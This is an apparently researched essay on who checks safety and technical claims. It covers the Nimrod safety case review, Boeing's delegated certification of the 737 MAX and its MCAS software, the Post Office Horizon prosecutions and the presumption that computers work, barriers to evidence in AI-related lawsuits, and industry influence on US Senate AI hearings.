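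Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The ministry's standard defined a safety case as a compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe. He proposed replacing this with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). Authors who have to prove that an aircraft is safe have a reason to play down an open hazard, whereas showing how they are managing the risks would require them to say what they are doing about it.

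Writing the safety case in-house keeps knowledge with the people who need it and removes the manufacturer's influence, but the armed services also have an interest in keeping their aircraft flying. Haddon-Cave made independence one of his four principles for airworthiness, alongside leadership, people and simplicity, and wanted it throughout the regulatory system, from setting safety policy to auditing and enforcement. But he also proposed that the regulator should own the risk case, which could leave it judging work it was responsible for.

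A short safety case also makes outside review harder, because the reviewer needs the detailed evidence it leaves out. Lord Cullen's solution was for the safety case to list the methods used and refer readers to the details.

### Apologies and a new regulator

BAE Systems first responded that the cause of the accident would never be finally determined, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it would take time to digest the Review and would seek to learn from it. The day after the Review was published, BAE Systems apologised unreservedly and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The ministry also apologised, for itself and the RAF, and acknowledged that it had failed in its duty.

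In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle according to a presentation from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2014). One of the four it rejected was to rename safety cases. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued the same day as the government's response, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the plans for an independent airworthiness authority, a new accident investigation system and a structure of duty holders, the people who answer for the safety of particular operations. The MAA began work on 1 April 2010.

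The MAA is independent of the people who operate the aircraft, but it is part of the ministry that pays for them. *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual on safety cases for military aircraft, makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for identifying and managing risks. In 2013 Haddon-Cave praised the authority as well on the way to becoming a world-class organisation, though he had recommended creating it himself.

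*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a self-published critique, argues that Haddon-Cave dated the decline in airworthiness too late. It says the decline began with a cost-saving policy of 1987 and that he disregarded evidence of this. If so, the cuts after 1998 explain less of what went wrong and different officers share the blame, but what happened at the handover meetings is unchanged.

### The case for keeping safety cases

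Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" in his 2017 speech, but thought organisations had abused them by using the paperwork as a comfort blanket. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, notes that the military had required safety cases only since 2002 and that other industries had also struggled to write good ones. It concludes that safety cases are worthless unless engineers and operators make safety part of their daily work. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) also traces part of the Nimrod failure to the culture of the organisation that produced the safety case.

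This kind of argument is hard to refute, since its defenders can blame any failed safety case on the people who wrote it. The Nimrod story gives them somewhat better support. The hot duct had been on the aircraft for more than 30 years when BAE Systems listed it as a numbered hazard. The company's review missed the danger from the refuelling system, but it identified the pipe that probably ignited the fuel. The failures came afterwards, when the company left the entry unfinished and two organisations accepted it.

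A safety case can do harm if it persuades people to stop looking for hazards. It is unclear whether safety cases prevent more accidents than they encourage. *Ethical Assurance* calls the evidence inconclusive, because useful statistics are hard to collect and industries prepare safety cases so differently that researchers cannot easily separate the document's effect from that of the organisation around it.

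## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer's own staff

Boeing's own employees did most of the checking of the 737 MAX airliner on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whereas the Ministry of Defence hired a separate company to check the Nimrod safety case. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

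Most of the public evidence about who knew of the danger comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Over 18 months, the committee's staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed Boeing managers and FAA officials. Only the Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, so its judgements call for more caution than the internal emails it quotes.

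### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

US law has let the FAA delegate certification work for more than 50 years, because the agency has few engineers and a manufacturer's employees know the product. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, some of them independent consultants, and each had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises companies, and experienced ones can choose and manage their own delegates. Boeing had about 1,500 delegates, officially called authorised representatives. Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

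The FAA was supposed to hand over low-risk, well-understood work to manufacturers and keep anything new or critical to safety. By 2018 four US manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. For the MAX, the FAA gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, including safety documents on the new software that the FAA had at first kept.

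The industry had helped expand the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers' own staff. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with manufacturers on problems in its certification process. Ali Bahrami, an FAA manager, and a Boeing adviser on delegated certification co-chaired the resulting committee, and the FAA expanded delegation on the committee's recommendations.

After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and other aviation authorities. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees. Of these, 24 were engineers, or about one for every 60 delegates, and only six were senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the job.

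Delegation can also make such a shortage worse, because engineers who stop examining designs get less practice at judging them. The panel suspected that this had happened on the MAX, where FAA engineers may not have been involved enough to gain the technical insight needed to assess compliance. In a later survey, some FAA employees complained that the agency chose managers without regard to technical skill, and one compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy guns to a knife fight. In February 2017 three unions warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent, and that auditing designs afterwards was unlikely to catch unsafe ones. The reorganisation came too late to affect the MAX, but the unions also said that the office overseeing Boeing was already putting few resources into oversight.

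### Software to make the MAX handle like older 737s

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo by putting larger engines on the 737 rather than designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, engine thrust could now tip the nose up further and risk a stall. In a tight turn that the FAA requires in certification tests, the control column's resistance also slackened when it should have changed smoothly.

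Boeing first tried small vanes on the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to the previous 737. It wanted pilots of the older aircraft to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

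Boeing fitted an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software would push the nose down in level flight. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to such an activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its delegates knew about it. The House committee's staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents.

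US rules grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed the crew would recognise and correct it quickly. That rating allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor. If Boeing had treated the slow reaction in the simulator as something an ordinary crew might do, it would have needed a second sensor or some other safeguard.

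At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and a delegate agreed. In December 2015 a delegate asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

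### The 2016 redesign

Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the head of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved a more powerful MCAS. The software could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, compared with 0.6 before. The first version had also required a high g-force to activate. Low-speed stalls do not involve high g-forces, so Boeing dropped this condition, and a single faulty angle-of-attack reading could now trigger the system.

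Teal later told the committee's staff that when he approved the change he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers. After the redesign, Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

Within hours of the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the approval.

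The FAA officials in the pilot training office who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign. The office that oversaw Boeing had delegated the certification of MCAS and did not know either, because Boeing had not updated its certification plans. Both offices learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash. FAA test pilots in a third office knew about it from the flight tests but did not tell their colleagues, so Boeing's silence was not the only reason the rest of the agency did not know.

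In June 2016 MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft. A Boeing delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, including test pilots, discounted those concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he did not think so, although a pilot fighting the system might end up badly out of trim. Boeing made small adjustments, concluded that the design broke no requirement, and did not pass the delegate's concerns to the FAA.

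After the crashes, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. Delegates had raised both more than two years before the first crash. They were competent to see the problem, as the brake engineer in the shuttle example would be, but they were not obliged to report it to the FAA once their colleagues had explained it away.

A delegate also stayed silent about a fault that clearly broke the rules. In August 2017 Boeing realised that an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors gave different readings did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. The alert was not considered critical to safety, but it had to work because it was part of the approved design. The delegate accepted a plan to fix it in 2020, and Boeing continued to deliver the aircraft.

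On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew on the same aircraft struggled against more than 20 MCAS activations before the plane crashed into the sea.

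### What the investigators concluded

The Joint Authorities panel concluded that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that those specialists had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The panel thought FAA technical staff who fully understood the system would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls.

In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. Because Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough.

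Surveys suggest that delegates and regulators were both under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Leverkuhn and Teal knew of the survey but did not consider the pressure a significant problem. The figures do not show how often pressure changed a decision.

In a survey of FAA staff, 56 per cent of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Across the agency's wider aviation safety organisation, 43 per cent thought it did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff answered, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. But respondents were not dissatisfied with everything, since 71 per cent said their immediate manager supported safety. Their complaints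 were mainly about senior leaders.

The House committee's staff described three cases in which FAA managers set aside their own specialists' advice. In the first, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the Boeing 787's lithium batteries in a steel container, but managers left the decision to Boeing's delegates, who judged a container unnecessary. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel enclosure vented to the outside.

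FAA specialists objected that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable. An expert panel and a review board agreed, but FAA management approved the design against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts. In 2019 the FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected the company's plan to remove copper foil that protected the 787's wing fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil. Bahrami, by then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that manufacturers could build whatever they liked at their own financial risk, as long as they did not deliver it without approval.

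The battery fires confirmed the engineer's advice, but no accident has shown who was right in the other two disputes. Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who can be too cautious, but the staff found no substantive rebuttal of the experts' concerns about the rudder cable. Hiring more engineers would do the agency little good if its managers could dismiss their findings without answering them.

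Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which then had a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests that the FAA ran after the crashes, during the work to return the MAX to service. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### Boeing's account and the case for delegation

Boeing denied hiding MCAS. In a letter to the House committee in September 2020, its lawyer wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the software over many years, by name and as a new system. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had not concealed the software's existence from regulators, but thought the company had played it down. Regulators could also know that the system existed without knowing that its power had quadrupled. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that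 two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022.

Supporters of delegation point to the expertise it makes available. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to the travel blog View from the Wing in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. No plausible budget would let the FAA close that gap. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate, and a committee that the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes supported keeping the system.

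Supporters also cite the safety record. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death while operating more than 10 million flights a year. But most of the aircraft in service then were designed before the FAA fully introduced company-wide delegation in 2009, so the record mainly reflects the older arrangement. Regulators later grounded two Boeing aircraft developed under the new arrangement, the 787 and the MAX. Two aircraft from one company are not enough evidence that the new arrangement was at fault, and the House committee did not examine other manufacturers.

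The gap in numbers is a good reason to let Boeing's engineers do the tests and calculations, but not to let Boeing choose the delegates, set their pay and filter what they tell the FAA. The older system also used company employees, but the FAA appointed them. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier delegates knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

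### The 2020 reforms

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its rules. Manufacturers of large airliners must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the failure modes of any system that changes the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. This would cover MCAS whatever hazard rating the manufacturer gave it, so a delegate could no longer cite the lack of a disclosure rule as a reason for keeping quiet about such a system.

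Under the Act, the FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating its approval. Had this rule applied to the 737 MAX, an FAA employee should have asked why Boeing expected pilots to react within four seconds. The Act also lets the FAA approve each new delegate, protects delegates' right to speak to the agency directly, and sets penalties for supervisors who harass or interfere with them. It authorised money to recruit technical staff as well.

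These changes would have addressed much of what went wrong with MCAS, but they still depend on FAA engineers who can understand what manufacturers disclose. Two months after the Act passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's delegates. The FAA accepted all 14 of its recommendations. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the Act found that Boeing had made its delegates more independent by reorganising their management, but could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings.

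### Returning authority to Boeing

The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegated authority. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In 2022 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 787 because of production faults.

FAA officials tried to return this power in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections had been increasing, and that they had based the 787 decision on three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the plan stalled. A later audit found further weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's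 office (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*).

The FAA's next attempt at delegation was more careful. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years, and from September Boeing and the agency issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that inspections had found comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing certify all finished MAX and 787 aircraft again. The FAA says it will continue to inspect and audit production and monitor Boeing's safety culture.

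Comparing the two sets of weeks was a better test than three inspections, although Boeing knew the FAA was watching and had strong reason to be careful. The comparison tested only whether Boeing builds aircraft to the approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so an inspector checking either crashed aircraft would have had no reason to object to it. The 2026 decision does not let Boeing approve the design of new versions, such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on its own.

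## The supplier's engineer as expert witness in the Post Office Horizon cases

In the Post Office cases, an engineer from the company that developed the Horizon software vouched for it in English criminal courts, much as Boeing's delegates had vouched for their employer's design to a regulator. The engineer's evidence was used against defendants who had used the software and said its figures were wrong.

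The Horizon software kept the accounts of Britain's post office branches. ICL, which Fujitsu later took over, built it, and the Post Office introduced it across the country in 2000. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the subpostmaster who ran it had to make up the difference, and could dispute the figure only by ringing a helpline. Some subpostmasters paid with their own or borrowed money. Others entered false cash totals, because a branch could not start a new trading period until its accounts balanced. The Post Office then prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. It brought these cases as a private prosecutor, although it was also the supposed victim.

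### The presumption that a computer works

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in 1997 that this rule served "no useful purpose". The Post Office had wanted the rule repealed, according to the Law Gazette. Parliament repealed it, and the courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was not.

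The presumption is less reasonable than it sounds. Most software works most of the time, but prosecutors do not pick cases at random. Suppose that in one month Horizon gets the accounts right at 9,999 of 10,000 branches, and that one of the 10,000 subpostmasters steals. Two branches then show a shortfall, and one of the two subpostmasters is innocent, although the software was right at 99.99 per cent of branches. An opinion article in Computer Weekly similarly argues that trials tend to involve freakish events rather than smooth routine, and that defendants are outsiders who cannot know what is happening inside a complex system.

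Fujitsu held records that could have shown whether a shortfall came from a fault in Horizon or from the branch. Its audit data captured every keystroke in a branch. Its specialists wrote an incident report when the helpline passed them a complaint, and a higher-level Known Error Log drew these reports together. The Post Office had a contractual right to all these records. But as far as the Court of Appeal could establish in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Post Office had not disclosed the incident reports or the error log in the prosecution of any of the 42 appellants.

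The old rule might not have saved these defendants, since the Post Office could have called a Fujitsu engineer to say that Horizon was working. But it would have made the prosecution address in every case whether the system was working, even when the defendant did not know the software could be at fault.

### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra became a subpostmistress in 2005 and ran the branch at West Byfleet in Surrey. In January 2008 auditors found £74,609.84 less at the branch than Horizon showed. Misra blamed thefts by staff, and admitted falsifying the cash figures because she was afraid of losing her job. She pleaded guilty to false accounting but denied theft. Her first trial collapsed at the start, in May 2009, when she also questioned Horizon's reliability.

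Her lawyers then made numerous disclosure requests, including for Horizon data and for information on a bug that had affected the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. Post Office staff objected to the cost of the data, because the contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests they could make each year. The defence eventually received filtered audit data covering only part of the period, which the prosecution had not examined for bugs or signs of theft. Misra's lawyers asked the court three times to stop the case because of the missing material, and failed each time.

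Professor Charles McLachlan wrote six reports for the defence. He suggested that Horizon's screens might lead staff to enter wrong figures, that the system might fail to process some transactions, and that the Callendar Square bug might have caused the losses. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu employee, responded for the prosecution. He ruled out the Callendar Square bug and rejected most of the other suggestions. He conceded that he could not exclude errors in the system, but said they could not account for losses on this scale.

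McLachlan and Jenkins both gave evidence to the jury. McLachlan did not work for Fujitsu, but he had to argue from what might have gone wrong with the software, whereas Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, could draw on the company's knowledge of it. Cross-examination had exposed a weak theory at the Mackenzie Valley inquiry, but the companies there had to list their studies in advance.

Days before the trial, the Post Office and Fujitsu had discussed another bug, and Jenkins had written a report proposing a fix. The bug affected only the new online version of Horizon, not the one Misra had used, but the Post Office later conceded that it should have told the defence about it anyway. The jury convicted Misra of theft on 21 October 2010, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The next day a senior Post Office lawyer reported that the prosecution had managed to "destroy" an attack on Horizon,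 and hoped that the case would deter others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

The Court of Appeal later noted a dispute over whether the Post Office had used Jenkins as an independent expert. It observed that he could not have been one because he worked for Fujitsu. It did not decide whether any Post Office or Fujitsu witness had deliberately lied.

### The review the Post Office put off

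Two months before Misra's trial, an internal Post Office report advised against an independent review of Horizon. It warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. The Post Office preferred to cite its court record, and in January 2012 its board heard that it had won every prosecution that relied on Horizon's integrity. Each conviction made the next defendant's complaint look less plausible, although none of the earlier courts had seen the error log either.

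Later that year the Post Office did hire outside reviewers, Second Sight, who concluded that Horizon could in some circumstances be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that advised on the prosecutions, told the Post Office that it had breached its duty by not disclosing known bugs, and that people already convicted were still entitled to the information. On his advice the Post Office set up a weekly call to collect reports of faults. Within weeks he heard that someone had ordered the minutes of one call destroyed. He warned that a decision not to keep such records could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

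### What the experts found in Bates v Post Office

Alan Bates and more than 500 other subpostmasters sued the Post Office in the High Court. This time an independent expert for each side could examine the Known Error Log and the incident reports. The experts agreed that Horizon had numerous bugs. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave his decision in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). He found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had done so with lasting effect. He called the original Horizon "not remotely robust" and compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth was flat.

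The Callendar Square bug in Horizon stopped terminals in the same branch from sharing their records, so a clerk who had moved cash from one to another might not see the transfer and would enter it again. The accounts then counted the money twice, and the branch appeared to be short.

The Post Office and Fujitsu had discussed the receipts and payments mismatch bug before Misra's trial. The bug could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when the branch had a loss or a gain, and in 2010 it affected about 40 branches. A note from that time listed three remedies. Fujitsu could alter the branch's figures, which might prompt questions about tampering. The Post Office could correct the difference through its normal accounting process, which might show branches that Horizon could lose data. Or the Post Office could write off the loss and leave the figures alone, although some subpostmasters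 might be owed money. The note also recorded a concern that branches could use the bug to blame Horizon for later discrepancies.

Fraser also found that Fujitsu could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An inserted entry would look as though the subpostmaster had made it, so a defendant shown such an entry could not prove that it was not hers.

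The judge and the experts could compare the subpostmasters' complaints with dated records of faults, written by the people who maintained the software, so they did not need a better theory than McLachlan's. Getting that far still took a group action by hundreds of people and years of what Fraser called "bitterly contested" litigation. Few defendants facing a shortfall of £20,000 could have paid for similar litigation.

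### Convictions, redress and the public inquiry

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 appellants, including Misra. It held that they could not have had a fair trial, and that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to the conscience of the court. The Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss. The Post Office said the other three cases did not depend on Horizon, and those appeals failed. The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed more convictions that July.

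Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) cites an estimate that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015. Parliament took the unusual step of quashing convictions through an Act that came into force in May 2024. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

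In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report, which covered the human impact and compensation. Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, and that the Post Office maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate. Individual criminal responsibility is a matter for the police, who said at the end of November 2026 that they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

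### Reforming the presumption

The presumption has outlasted the convictions. A group of lawyers and computing specialists sent the Ministry of Justice proposals for reform in November 2020, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). The ministry asked for evidence on the subject from January to April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the responses. In March 2026 peers complained in the House of Lords that the presumption remained in place and asked whether changes to court procedure rules would deal with it (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

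The ministry is cautious because simply restoring the 1984 wording might require prosecutors to prove that a phone was working before they could use a text message, and driving cases alone involve very large numbers of prosecutions. It therefore suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of AI, and leaving out messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. This would cover the Post Office cases, but a new burden of proof would do little for defendants if prosecutors could meet it with a statement from the developer, so defendants would also need the error log.

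### Proof in AI cases

Similar disputes have begun over AI. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined North American cases about AI and other automated systems. They list seven advantages that companies hold, and they found that claims often fail before trial because of a circular barrier. The challenger cannot justify a request for access without information that only the company has, and the company need not grant access until the request is justified.

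| What the company controls | Why a challenger needs it |
|---|---|
| Model | To test the system on other inputs |
| Data | To see what went into training and evaluation |
| Documentation | To learn about design decisions that are hard to infer from outside |
| Logs from use after release | To see how the system behaved in practice |
| Expertise | To ask for the right things and rebut technical claims |
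| Computing power | To run large tests or reproduce a model |
| Infrastructure | To use the tools that make such analysis practical |

Defendants in the Horizon cases mainly lacked logs, documentation and expertise. Examining AI takes more computing power and specialised tools. An expert can read an error log on a laptop, but testing a large model may require machines that few claimants can afford.

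The same authors also found courts relying on developers' accounts of their own products. Criminal defendants in the United States have sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect, and courts refused in 21 of the 24 proceedings where this was disputed. A California court refused in 2015 partly because published studies had validated the program, but the program's developer, who testified for the prosecution, had produced much of that evidence. In 2021 a New Jersey court observed that he had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies before it, and allowed access. The defence there could cite a similar program whose code another court had ordered to be made public. An audit of that code had found an undocumented design choice that was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

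Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges. In the first part, the judge decides whether the challenger can already prove her claim and whether she could prove it with everything the company has. The judge continues only if she can't prove it now but could with everything the company has. In the second part, the judge divides the requested access's benefit to the challenger by its risk to the company, and compares the result with the same ratio for the least access that would let her reproduce the basis of her claim.

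Suppose a publisher says that a chatbot copied its articles. The minimum is to let the publisher question the model. If that has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2, the ratio is 5. A supervised search of the training data, with a benefit of 30 and a risk of 5, has a ratio of 6 and passes. A full copy of the data might have a benefit of 40 and a risk of 40, so its ratio is 1 and it fails.

In the third part, the company can offer a substitute that is just as useful for proving the point and has at least as good a ratio, such as test results and supervised access instead of source code. It could also keep the material secret and let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion, much as the furnace buyer assumes the worst about a seller who shows no certificate.

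The test would have given Misra's lawyers a better argument than they had, because it starts from what a challenger needs and does not let confidentiality override everything else. But the risk of disclosure is hard to measure, since the company knows the most about it and has a reason to exaggerate it. The Post Office could have claimed that releasing the error log was very risky because other defendants would use it. A judge would have to disregard that kind of risk, since otherwise a company would have a stronger case for secrecy the more faults it had to hide.

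## Who supplied the technical evidence on AI to the US Congress and federal agencies

Members of Congress hear about AI from witnesses at public hearings and from the companies, universities and campaign groups that send them advice. Federal agencies ask for written comments, which anyone can submit. Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the evidence on AI came from the industry, both at a set of Senate hearings and in the comments to agencies.

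### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

In 2023 and 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at the first, and later witnesses included executives of Microsoft, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the 15 hours of recordings. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of about three lines by theme to find ideas about AI that company witnesses and senators shared.

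She identified three ideas: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in keeping with national values. In her view, industry representatives supplied these ideas, senators took them up, and strict regulation came to look unworkable or un-American. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for example, asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach.

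Leach's clearest example is a qualification that was dropped between two hearings. At the first, Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with problems such as climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not do so. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limit. A senator deciding whether to slow a technology down needs to know whether the benefits he would give up already exist or are only hoped for.

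However, Blumenthal made the remark in passing, and nothing in it shows that he got the idea from Altman. Another of Leach's examples gives more reason for caution. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third, and either of them could have picked it up almost anywhere.

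The boldest claim came from an academic, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He estimated that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach points out that Russell did not explain the figure at the hearing. Russell and another witness that day, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Blumenthal said he did not think a pause would happen. He was predicting how companies would behave in what he called a gold rush, so better technical evidence might not have changed his mind.

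Leach is a critic of the industry who doubts that AI will ever live up to its promoters' claims. Her point about the lost qualification does not depend on that doubt, because Altman stated the limit himself. But she looked for ideas that served the industry, and she illustrates them with quotations without reporting how often each came up or was contradicted. Altman also told the senators that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. A thematic reading can show how a claim's wording changed between speakers, but not what senators believed beforehand or whether anything they heard affected a bill.

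### Who the witnesses were

Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. She labels eight of them simply as tech industry and gives five more current or former industry ties, usually alongside academic or research work. The other eight were four academics, three representatives of news and broadcasting organisations, and New Hampshire's secretary of state. Thirteen out of 21 is almost the same proportion as ten out of sixteen, so the error hardly weakens her argument. But the thirteen include William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and testified at the hearing on insiders' perspectives. It makes little sense to count him on the company's side, because a former employee can tell a committee what a company has left out.

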